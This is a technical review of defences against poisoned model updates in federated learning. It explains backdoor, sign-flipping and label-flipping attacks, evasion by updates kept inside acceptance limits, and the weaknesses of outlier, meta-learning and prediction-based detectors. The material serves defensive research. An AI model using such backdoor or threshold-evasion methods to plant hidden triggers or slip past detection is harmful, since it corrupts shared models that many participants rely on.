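# Detecting malicious model updates in federated learning with meta-learning and anomaly detection

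## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the measures of detection

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the shared model on its own records and sends a coordinating server only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. Because the server never sees the records, it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether the client trained at all. A malicious client can therefore send an update that damages the shared model or plants a hidden behaviour in it.

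Detection here means identifying malicious updates during training, early enough for the server to exclude them. The main techniques discussed below are outlier detection, which scores each update by how far it departs from what honest clients usually send, and meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. The hope is that a detector trained this way on many attacks would also handle unseen attacks, meaning types absent from its training.

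### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are good training data but too private to upload. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

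Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters wₜ. Client k makes one or more passes through its own nₖ examples, moving the parameters a little each time in the direction that lowers its error, and ends up with its own version wₖ. Its update is the difference, Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ. The server then combines the updates with an aggregation rule, which in the original method is a weighted average:

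wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here n is the total number of examples the participating clients hold, so a client with more data has more weight. For example, if three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples send updates of +2, −1 and +1 for a single parameter, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the parameter moves by 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = +0.5. The server then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

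Nothing in that formula limits the size of an update. If the smallest client sends −50 in place of +2, the parameter moves by −4.7, and the other nine-tenths of the data hardly matter. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: under any fixed weighted sum, one client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may behave arbitrarily, whether through malice or through a fault.)

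### Poisoned updates

Attackers can poison the training data and then train as usual, or they can tamper with the training or the update directly. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, sort attacks along this line and also by aim. An untargeted attack lowers the shared model's accuracy in general, while a targeted one goes after particular outputs. Experiments on detectors keep returning to a handful of basic attacks:

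- In sign flipping, the client reverses the direction of its update, often enlarging it as well.
- In an added-noise attack, the client submits random numbers, or mixes them into its update.
- In label flipping, the client trains on examples whose labels it has changed to wrong ones.
- In a backdoor attack, the client trains the model to give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a certain trigger, such as a small patch of pixels.
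- In a split backdoor, several malicious clients each teach the model one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later presents the whole.

Poisoning attacks vary widely in how much visible harm they do. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that jointly train a classifier of network traffic. When two of the sites reversed their updates and enlarged them fourfold, the model's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally, fell from 0.706 to 0.091 under plain averaging. When two sites flipped labels instead, it fell only to 0.673.

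A backdoor may barely reduce the shared model's ordinary accuracy, so a server that monitors only that accuracy could miss the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. On handwritten digits, average accuracy was 94.2% under the standard backdoor attack, compared with 95.1% under no attack. The backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants, averaged 73.3%.

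Many defences do not try to identify malicious clients. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, separate detection-based defences, which identify and remove malicious clients, from prevention-based ones, which reduce the harm and leave every client in place. Much of the prevention-based work replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the trimmed mean, which takes each parameter separately, discards a set fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest summed distance to all the updates. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects the single update with the smallest summed squared distance to its nearest neighbours.

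Krum is hard to evaluate as a detector because it keeps one update and discards the rest without judging any of them malicious. Its variant Multi-Krum keeps several updates and averages them. Other published defences do not flag any clients. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), for example, sets client weights from validation feedback.

### Outlier detection, and why honest updates set it off

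An outlier detector reduces each update Δ to a single score s(Δ), ideally low for honest updates and high for malicious ones. It flags the update if s(Δ) > τ, where τ is the threshold.

The score can be as simple as the update's length (its norm) or its distance from the other updates in the round. It can also be the angle between the update and a reference that the server computes from root data, a small clean dataset of its own. *GShield* (2025) first learns the distribution of similarities between honest updates, then compares each new update with it. In *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the server plants a watermark in the shared model and checks whether it survives a client's training, because planting a new backdoor tends to erase the watermark.

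The threshold deserves as much attention as the score but usually gets less. Some rules reject a fixed number of updates instead of applying a cut-off, so they produce false alarms whenever there are fewer attackers than that number. Aljumaily and colleagues set Multi-Krum to drop the updates from three of the ten sites in every round, which suits a federation with three attackers. In runs with no attackers, it still dropped three, or 30% of the honest updates.

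The honest updates that a detector discards are far from random, because clients hold different kinds of data. McMahan and colleagues listed this as a defining property of federated learning, noting that a phone's data reflect one user's habits and need not resemble the population's. Such data are called non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". Each update moves the model in a direction that lowers the error on the client's own examples. Suppose a model sorts images into ten classes, and an honest client holds images from only two of them. Training on those images pushes the model towards those two classes and away from the other eight, so the client's update differs sharply from those of clients with a balanced mix. A label-flipping client may also follow the training procedure faithfully, but on falsely labelled data, and the server has only the two unusual updates with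 which to tell these clients apart.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the images very unevenly among 100 clients, one of them a backdoor attacker, and drew ten clients at random in each round. The attacker's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and their direction was near the middle of the honest range, so a detector looking for extreme updates would have flagged the wrong clients. Misjudgments rose with the length of a client's updates and with how much that length varied, so they fell on honest clients with unusual updates.

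In the oilfield simulation, the share of honest updates rejected depended heavily on the threshold. The protocol of Aljumaily and colleagues accepts an update only if it is shorter than a set multiple of the server's own root-data update and points in roughly the same direction. In attack-free runs, it rejected 43.5% of honest updates with the limit at 1.5 times the reference length and 0.9% at 3.5 times. At the tighter limit, it accepted updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic 82.4% of the time, but from the most atypical third only 33.7% of the time. Multi-Krum had the same bias, accepting 93.5% and 40.7% respectively. The excluded sites held the rare classes that the other sites had joined the federation to learn about.

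Loosening the limit eliminated nearly all the false alarms and did not change the protection against sign flipping. But ordinary backdoor updates, which were small and pointed in much the same direction as the reference, got through, and backdoor accuracy reached 100%. When the attackers tripled the size of those updates, backdoor accuracy was still 87%.

Detection also depends on the training round. In an experiment in *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026), a client with all its labels flipped stood out clearly in the second round but became harder to distinguish later, because averaging drew all the models together. That system therefore looks for outliers in round two, repeats the check a few times and counts how often each client is flagged. Honest clients with skewed data were flagged in at most two of five repeats. False alarms can also become more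 common as training continues. When Aljumaily and colleagues tightened their test of direction, the share of honest updates it flagged rose to 32–33% in rounds 20 to 30.

Zhang and colleagues found that uneven data weakens defences across the field. Against untargeted attacks, several defences kept average accuracy at about 80% or more when clients held similar data. With uneven data, only FLTrust did so, by weighting each update by its agreement with a root-data reference. The next best defence averaged about 66%. These figures measure the accuracy of the shared model, not how many attackers were detected.

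### Meta-learning

If one fixed score fails against some attacks, a server might instead use meta-learning to learn what to look for and adapt as attacks change. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known meta-learning method. MAML uses two nested loops to search for initial parameters θ from which a model can learn a new task well in a few training steps.

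The inner loop takes one task and a few examples from it, and makes an ordinary training step:

θ' = θ − α∇L(θ)

L is the error on that task, ∇L(θ) is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and α is the step size. The outer loop then tests the adapted parameters θ' on fresh examples from the same task, adds up the errors over a batch of tasks, and shifts the starting point so as to reduce the total:

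θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ')

The sum runs over the tasks i, β is a second step size, and the outer gradient is taken with respect to θ. The outer loop therefore optimizes the starting point θ only for its performance after adaptation.

The outer gradient is computationally demanding because θ' already contains a gradient, so differentiating through it introduces second derivatives. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is (I − α∇²L(θ)) ∇L(θ'), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Software can avoid constructing the full Hessian, but it still needs extra computation, which grows with every inner step.

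Reptile, from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, does without it. The algorithm picks a task, trains on it for several ordinary steps to reach some point θ̃, and moves the start part of the way there:

θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile uses only first derivatives. With a single inner step, it would be the same as ordinary training on the average of all tasks. With two or more, the later gradients are computed at points that earlier steps have already reached. Nichol and colleagues used a series expansion to show that this favours starting points where a step on one batch of a task's examples also helps on another batch. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that Reptile saves time and memory but performs somewhat worse in some settings.

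A toy problem in the Reptile paper shows why a model fitted to the average of many tasks can fail on each one. Each task is to fit a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase. The waves average to zero over all phases, so a model trained on all of them at once learns a flat line at zero, which is useless for any particular wave. A model initialized with Reptile also starts with a roughly flat line, but after 32 training steps on ten points from a new wave, it closely fits the whole curve. Attacks may be somewhat similar. A reversed update and a small backdoor update differ from honest behaviour in different ways, so a detector fitted to their average could miss both.

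Meta-learning that treats attacks as tasks needs a definition of a single attack. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each malicious client by its objective (targeted or untargeted), its method, and its configuration, such as which trigger it uses. An attack type is the list of these descriptions for all malicious clients. Before training starts, the server draws attack types from a prior distribution and simulates them. An earlier version, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023), gives pseudocode for the loop, which samples a batch of attack types, adapts the defence to each by one step, and then improves the shared starting point. For a detector, the corresponding task would be to tell honest from malicious updates under one attack, given a few labelled examples of each.

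Finn and colleagues keep their test tasks out of training. The equivalent here is to withhold a whole type of attack, since new examples of a familiar attack are a poor test of how well a detector handles unseen types. Labels are a harder problem because nobody knows which clients are malicious in live training, whereas the experimenter does in a simulation. A detector that adapts to a new attack during live training must therefore get its feedback from another source.

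Federated intrusion detection, a neighbouring field, uses the same tools for another purpose. *Personalized Few-Shot Federated Meta-Learning with Transfer Knowledge for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Rashid, Al Attar and Sharif, 2026) uses federated learning and MAML to recognise new kinds of malicious network traffic on wireless sensors. The system inspects traffic rather than client updates, so its results do not show whether a server can detect a malicious client.

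### Measuring a detector

Four measures describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of malicious updates that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it lets pass, so the two add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest updates that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is a poor substitute because with one attacker among 100 clients, a detector that flags nothing is right 99% of the time.

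None of the four measures reflects how much harm an attack does, and a protocol can limit that harm without detecting any malicious updates. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the acceptance rule and kept their updates just inside it. The protocol rejected none of these updates, but the rule limited what an accepted update could do. With three of the ten sites attacking, macro-F1 was 0.571, compared with 0.046 under plain averaging. When the attackers flipped labels instead, the protocol rejected 90% of the malicious updates, but the attack would have done little damage without it.

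Precision depends on something outside the detector's control, namely how many clients are malicious to begin with. Take a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and let it judge 100 clients once each. The flag counts below are expected values:

| Malicious clients among 100 | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 89% |
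| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 16% |

The detector is the same in every row. With 30 attackers, nearly nine in ten of its flags are correct, but with one attacker, five in six fall on honest clients, because there are 99 of them to flag by mistake. Experiments with many attackers therefore overstate the precision a detector would have in practice if real attackers are rare.

If the server randomly draws ten of 100 clients per round and one of the 100 is malicious, the attacker is absent from nine rounds in ten, and every flag in those rounds is false. The detector above would raise a false alarm about once every two rounds and catch the attacker about once every ten rounds.

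False alarms also accumulate over time. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and errors are independent from round to round, an honest client that takes part in 50 rounds has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of being flagged at least once. At the 0.9% rate of the looser limit in the oilfield simulation, the chance is still about 36%. The consequences depend on how the server responds to a flag. Leaving out one update does little harm, but expelling clients at their first flag would eventually remove all the honest ones.

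A server can reduce false alarms by requiring flags in two successive rounds. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate only to about 90%. But errors are probably not independent, because a client's data change slowly if at all, so a client whose update looked odd in one round will probably look odd in the next. In the oilfield simulation, the tight limit rejected about two in three updates from the most atypical third of sites. A server that expelled clients after repeated flags would have expelled those sites first.

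## A detector trained only on clean updates

A server that has no labels for its clients can still run honest training itself and learn what the resulting updates look like. Suyi Li, Yong Cheng and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020). The detector, which later work calls Spectral, learns only from clean examples, so unlike classifiers trained on simulated attacks, it doesn't depend on a set of known attacks. However, it can also flag honest clients that have unusual data.

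### Reconstruction error

Before federated training begins, the server trains a copy of the shared model on public data and records the weights at each step. A record can contain millions of weights, too many to use directly, so the server samples each record down to a short vector. It then trains a variational autoencoder on these vectors.

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses an input x into a much shorter code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the input and the rebuilt version x̃:

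e = ‖x − x̃‖²

The code is too short to hold every value, so the network has to rely on patterns in its training examples. For example, if two weights are always equal in clean training, one number can store both, and the network can reconstruct the pair (2, 2) exactly. It can't reconstruct (2, −2), because the closest pair with equal values is (0, 0), which gives a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8. Real networks apply the same principle to more complicated patterns among thousands of values.

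In the variational version, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the network draws the code at random from that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed prior p, usually a standard normal. This second term discourages the network from giving each training example its own code, which would amount to memorising the example.

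In each live round, the server samples every client's update in the same way and computes its reconstruction error. It flags clients whose error exceeds that round's mean and averages the remaining updates. Attackers cannot know the threshold beforehand, because the server can calculate it only after all the updates have arrived.

A year earlier, the same team had tried a simpler version in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019). They trained an ordinary autoencoder on model weights that the server had accumulated from earlier training, using 3,000 values drawn at random from one layer of an image classifier. Twenty clients took part in each round, and 30% of them misbehaved. One variant flagged every client whose anomaly score was above the mean. The other flagged nobody and weighted each client in inverse proportion to the square of its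 anomaly score, so a client with five times the score of another got one twenty-fifth of the weight for the same amount of data. Only the first variant is a detector, but both kept the shared model more accurate than Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median did.

### What the F1 scores leave open

The 2020 experiments used three datasets, covering image classification and sentiment analysis, with 100 clients a round and 20 to 50 attackers among them. Li, Cheng and colleagues summarised detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P and detection rate R:

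F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are. Spectral scored 1.00 against added noise, 0.97 to 1.00 against sign flipping and 0.87 to 1.00 against backdoors.

A score of 1.00 means no errors of either kind. Lower scores are harder to interpret because the paper gives no separate false-alarm rate. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a score of 0.87 could mean that the detector missed seven attackers and flagged no honest clients, for a detection rate of 77%. It could also mean that the detector caught all 30 attackers but flagged nine honest clients, for a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

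F1 is also useless when there are no attackers. The numerator of both P and R is the number of correctly flagged attackers, so in an attack-free round a detector scores zero whether it flags one honest client or 50.

### The mean as a threshold

When there are many attackers, the mean error is a sensible threshold. If 70 honest updates have errors near 1 and 30 malicious ones have errors near 10, the mean is (70 × 1 + 30 × 10) / 100 = 3.7, which clearly separates the two groups. Unlike trimmed means and Krum, this threshold doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers.

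As attackers become rarer, though, the mean falls towards the honest errors. The table below assumes that malicious errors stay at 10 and honest errors are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Attackers among 100 clients | Threshold | Share of honest updates flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.70 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 9% | 26% |
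| 1 | 1.09 | 33% | 3% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | no attackers to find |

The rule catches every attacker in the table, and the attacks are as blatant in the fourth row as in the first, but the number of honest clients it flags varies. Without an attacker, it flags about half of all clients if their errors are symmetric around the mean. Squared errors often have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median and lowers the share somewhat, to 37% for an exponential distribution. The share can be zero only if all clients have exactly the same error.

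In 2019, Li and colleagues mentioned the median as another possible threshold. It would be worse in this respect, because half of the clients lie above the median however many are attackers. With six attackers among 20 clients, it would flag ten clients, at least four of them honest.

In the 2020 paper's own experiments, however, Spectral reduced the shared model's accuracy by a negligible amount when all clients were benign. Both can be true, because the average of 50 honest updates is only about 1.4 times as noisy as the average of 100, if the clients differ at random. A server could therefore discard half of its honest updates in every round with little visible effect on accuracy. This makes accuracy a poor measure of false alarms, and a 2025 comparison of detectors was the first to count them directly in attack-free training.

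As in the oilfield simulation, the detector would probably wrongly flag the same clients round after round, in this case those whose data differ most from the server's public data.

### Later versions of the threshold

An outside test in *FREPD* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite weakness in Spectral. The test used handwritten digits spread over 1,000 devices, each holding only two of the ten digits, with 50 devices taking part per round. Spectral did fairly well against a single backdoor attacker. When 30% of the selected devices were attackers, backdoor accuracy was high because Spectral accepted some malicious updates as benign.

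Gu and colleagues blame the threshold, which they call naive, but it is probably only part of the cause. The mean always falls between the two groups of errors when they are tight and far apart, so misses at 30% suggest that honest and malicious errors overlapped, in which case no threshold could cleanly separate them, or that a few very large errors had pulled the mean up.

Their own system, FREPD, keeps the mean rule and adds a second test. It assumes the first five rounds are free of attackers, trains its variational autoencoder on the updates from those rounds, and fits a probability distribution, chosen from eight families, to their reconstruction errors. After that, an update must pass the mean threshold and have an error that is probable enough under the fitted distribution. The second test can catch attackers that the first missed, but it cannot readmit honest clients that the first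 rejected. Gu and colleagues report the shared model's accuracy and the backdoor accuracy, both better than Spectral's on the digits, but no detection or false-alarm rates.

Later designs changed the score but kept the mean threshold. In 2024, Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues argued in *FedCAM* that a sample of weights can miss a backdoor that alters the weights only slightly. Their server instead runs 100 test images through each client's model and records the activations (the outputs of one hidden layer). It subtracts the geometric median of all clients' activations and passes the result to an autoencoder that also receives the images' correct labels. The server then excludes any client with an above-average error. When 10% or 30% of clients tried to plant a backdoor, the shared model kept an accuracy of about 90% and the backdoor did not work. But all clients held similar data in these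 tests, which is the easiest case for an outlier detector. Changing the score also does not address the share of honest clients that fall above the mean in a round without an attack.

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, moved the threshold up. Their server needs no test images: it feeds 100 random noise inputs to each client's model and averages the activations. An autoencoder trained on the current shared model's own activations then supplies the reconstruction errors. The threshold is

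τ = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the round's errors and λ is set to 2. A result called Cantelli's inequality limits the share of any distribution that can lie at least λ standard deviations above its mean to 1/(1 + λ²). For λ = 2 that is 20%, and for normally distributed errors the actual share is about 2.3%. The bare mean corresponds to λ = 0, where the inequality gives no protection at all.

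The inequality behind this protection also limits how many attackers the detector can catch. It applies to all the errors in a round, no matter who sent them, so if at most a fifth of clients can be above the threshold, the detector can never catch more than a fifth. In the earlier example with 30 attackers, the standard deviation is 4.1 and the threshold rises to 11.9. All 30 malicious updates have errors of 10, so they get through, whereas using the mean alone as the threshold caught them all.

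Hallaji and colleagues tested federations of 50 clients with up to 20% attackers. When there are ten attackers, the rule cannot flag them all in the same round, because fewer than a fifth of the clients can be above the threshold. They still report that the shared model's accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the missed attackers seem to have done limited damage. In a separate test, lowering λ to 1 reduced misses but raised false alarms, and raising it to 3 did the reverse, so they chose 2.

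### A profile from attack-free rounds

Both rules have trouble because their threshold changes with the number of attackers in the round. A server can avoid this by setting a fixed threshold during rounds when all clients are presumed honest. *GShield*, from December 2025, uses 5, 10 or 15 of these "safe rounds".

In each safe round, the server takes the part of every client's gradient that belongs to the model's last layer and computes the cosine similarities between clients, which compare the directions of the gradients and ignore their length. A clustering algorithm splits the clients into two groups. The server keeps the larger, denser group and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarities. Averaged over the safe rounds, these give a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. From then on, the server accepts client i only if

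|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

where simᵢ is the client's similarity score and z a fixed cut-off. If honest scores followed the fitted curve, a cut-off of 1.96 would give a false-alarm rate of 5%, with or without attackers.

Honest scores are likely to spread more widely than that. The clustering step always produces two groups, so even in the safe rounds, when every client is assumed honest, the server labels some of them outliers or "low-quality" and leaves them out of the profile. The fitted σ then describes only typical clients, so honest clients with unusual data are more likely to be flagged. The profile is also fixed, whereas honest updates change as the model converges. The paper lists continual updating as future work.

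The experiments had 50 clients with uneven data, half of them taking part in each round, and 5% to 25% of all clients flipped the labels of one class. GShield's clearest gains were on CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset of network traffic. With 25% attackers and five safe rounds, the shared model correctly classified 76.8% of examples from the attacked class under GShield, against less than 0.3% under Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, a defence that combines clustering with limits on the size of updates. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it correctly classified 92.3% under GShield and 80.5% to 88.8% under the other defences. More safe rounds did not always help, as the CIC-Darknet2020 result with 25% attackers fell to 62.3% when there were 15.

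These are strong results against one kind of attack, but they measure the shared model's performance rather than the detector's. The paper's F1 scores also describe the shared model's classifications. GShield has no published detection or false-alarm rate, so the 5% above is still a calculation, not a measurement.

### SecureFed-AI

*SecureFed-AI* (Khudier, Abbas and Abdulhadi, 2026) does publish both rates. Its detector replaces the autoencoder with an Isolation Forest, an older method that relies on unusual points being easy to separate from the rest. The server first reduces each update to 11 summary statistics, including its mean, standard deviation, length and share of near-zero values. Each tree in the forest splits the updates at a random value of a randomly chosen statistic, and repeats this until every update stands alone. An update with extreme values tends to need only a few splits.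 The server averages each update's number of splits over 100 trees and converts the average to a threat score between 0 and 1.

The forest learns what is normal from the first three rounds. After that, the server flags any update that scores above 0.8, up to a limit of 40% of the clients in one round. The server also uses the scores to shift weight from plain averaging towards the trimmed mean and Krum as the average threat rises, which limits harm without identifying which clients are malicious.

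In the main test, four clients, one of them malicious, jointly trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their data were deliberately skewed, with between 20% and 80% positive reviews. The last column of the table is calculated from the two reported rates for one attacker and three honest clients.

| Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reported precision | Precision implied by the rates |
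|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 98.7% | 4.2% | 96.8% | 89% |
| Model poisoning, including sign flipping | 96.4% | 3.8% | 97.2% | 89% |
| Backdoor | 94.2% | 5.1% | 95.1% | 86% |
| Overall | 96.4% | 4.4% | 96.4% | 88% |

The columns are inconsistent with one another. The overall rates give a precision of 96.4% only if slightly more than half of the updates are malicious. The false-alarm rate also conflicts with the cap on flags. Forty per cent of four clients is 1.6, so the server can flag only one client per round, and false alarms can occur only in rounds where it doesn't flag the attacker. Those are at most 3.6% of rounds, which spread over three honest clients gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1.2%, not the reported 4.4%. Khudier and colleagues may have counted flags before applying the cap, or included rounds without an attack or runs with other numbers of clients. Until this is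 clear, the rates are best treated as approximate.

Four clients are also very few for this method. Three rounds give the forest only 12 updates to learn what is normal from, and the honest clients it is later tested on are the same ones it was trained on. In a federation of phones, it would keep receiving updates from clients that were not in its training data.

Khudier and colleagues also tested larger federations, and the detection rate fell only slightly, to 94.0% with 64 clients. They give no false-alarm rates for those sizes. If the 4.4% rate carried over and one client in 64 were malicious, the server would flag nearly three honest clients per round along with the attacker, and about one flag in four would be correct. The choice of features mattered more than the size of the federation. Using five statistics instead of 11 lowered detection in the main test from 96.4% to 89.7%.

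FREPD, GShield and SecureFed-AI all depend on an attack-free start, which the server cannot verify. If an attacker is present from the first round, the detector learns malicious updates as normal. Spectral avoids this by using public data, but those data must resemble the clients' data. Huang, in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, tries to avoid relying on either an attack-free start or public data. A first variational autoencoder picks out the updates that are probably clean, and a second learns the profile of normal updates from those alone. Huang reports that this filtered out malicious clients on handwritten digits with non-IID data, while the shared model stayed about as accurate as without an attack. However, any malicious updates that the first autoencoder selects will contaminate the second's profile, and an honest client with unusual data can be excluded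 from both the profile and the training.

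## Detectors that predict each client's next update

A client with unusual data may send updates that differ from other clients' but resemble its own from the previous round. Some detectors therefore compare each client's update with its own earlier ones. The server predicts the client's next update and treats a large gap between the prediction and the actual update as suspicious. This approach needs no public data and, in principle, no honest majority. However, it only works if honest training is predictable and clients take part often enough to give the server a history to predict from.

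### FLDetector's prediction

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*. It treats an honest client's update as the gradient of the error on that client's data. When the shared model moves, the mean value theorem gives the change in the gradient:

gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Hᵢ (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here gᵢ(t) is client i's gradient in round t, and Hᵢ is the Hessian of that client's error, averaged along the path between the two models. The server has every term on the right-hand side except Hᵢ, which depends on the client's private data. Hᵢ would also be too large to store, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. FLDetector instead uses one approximate Hessian H for all clients. It estimates the effect of H with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent changes in the shared model and in the combined updates.

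A model with a single parameter w shows how this exposes an attacker. Suppose the error on the clients' data is w², so the gradient is 2w and the Hessian is 2. When the shared model moves from w = 3 to w = 2.5, the server predicts that an honest client's gradient will change from 6 to 6 + 2 × (−0.5) = 5, and it does. A malicious client that reverses every update sent −6 in the previous round, so the server predicts −6 + 2 × (−0.5) = −7. The client sends −5 instead, an error of 2, because its reversed updates change in the wrong direction as the model moves.

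The server also mispredicts the updates of honest clients with different data, because the shared H is wrong for them. If a client's loss is 2w², its gradient falls from 12 to 10 while the server predicts 11, an error of 1. If the loss is 3w², the gradient falls from 18 to 15 while the server predicts 17, an error of 2, the same as the attacker's. *FLDetector* proves that honest clients have lower expected scores than attackers, but the proof assumes IID data, which rules this case out.

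Clients that only flip labels obey the formula too, so to FLDetector they look like honest clients with unusual data.

### A suspicion score over five rounds

FLDetector scores each client over the last ten rounds because one bad prediction is weak evidence. In each round, it divides the client's prediction error by the sum of all clients' errors, which makes rounds with large and small updates comparable. The client's suspicion score is the mean of these shares.

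The example below has four clients, of which D is malicious, and uses a window of five rounds. In round 1, the prediction errors are 4, 4, 4 and 8. They add up to 20, so the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Client | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| B, honest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
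| C, honest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| D, malicious | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.52 |

In round 3, client B has the largest error, perhaps because it has just collected new data. A detector that judged that round alone would have flagged B and passed D. Averaged over five rounds, however, B's score is less than half of D's. The averaging also makes the detector slow to react. If D began to behave honestly, its high shares would take five rounds to leave the average. If an attacker took over an honest client, some of that client's earlier low shares would stay in the average for just as long.

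FLDetector then decides whether there is an attack. It uses the Gap statistic, which compares how tightly the scores fit into groups with how tightly randomly scattered scores would. If one group describes the scores best, the server flags nobody. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and flags the group with the higher average score. In the example, a split would separate D from the other three.

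This improves on thresholds set at the mean error, which flag some honest clients in almost every attack-free round. But the test can only show that clients form two groups, and honest clients may do that on their own. If a third of hospitals use a different scanner and their updates are harder to predict, the server could flag all of them at once.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested FLDetector on three datasets with 28% attackers and reported accurate detection under several attacks. The conditions suited the method, since every client took part in every round and detection began only at round 50, when each client already had a long record. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which shares an author with the FLDetector paper, found that the method often could not identify the malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to non-IID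 data. Dou and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared detectors.

### FLANDERS

*Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2025) presents FLANDERS, which learns its forecast from the clients' past models instead of deriving it from a Hessian. The method covers only untargeted attacks.

The server arranges the models it receives in round t into a matrix Θₜ, with one column per client and one row per parameter. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters. It then assumes that each matrix follows from the one before:

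Θₜ = A Θₜ₋₁ B + Eₜ

This is a matrix autoregressive model. A describes how the parameters influence one another, B describes how the clients influence one another, and Eₜ is random noise. The server chooses A and B to minimise the squared difference between the model's forecasts and the matrices already received. Because the best A depends on B and vice versa, the server alternates between solving for A with B fixed and solving for B with A fixed.

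A client's anomaly score is the distance between its forecast column and the column it actually sends:

sᵢ = ‖θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ‖

In a simple case, A shrinks every parameter by 10% and B leaves the clients separate. If a client sent (2, 1) in the last round, its forecast is (1.8, 0.9). An update of (1.7, 0.9) would then score 0.1, while (−1.8, 0.9) would score 3.6. The server ranks the clients by score, keeps the k lowest and discards the rest.

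Krum and the median need an honest majority because they rely on the middle of the updates, which a large enough group of attackers can move. FLANDERS compares each client's update with a forecast for that client, so 80 attackers do not look normal just because they send similar models.

That argument depends on a clean history. If a poisoned model entered the record, the same attacker's next poisoned model would resemble it and get a low score. The server therefore replaces each flagged model with an earlier one from the same client, or with the current shared model, before it fits the forecast again. This also lets a client back in once it behaves honestly again. But there is no history in the first round, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend starting with a robust aggregation rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean, which an attacking majority could defeat. They say their attacks start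 in round 1, but their plot of accuracy under 80% attackers shows the attack starting in round 3. By then the server has two honest rounds to learn from, which is the full length of its window.

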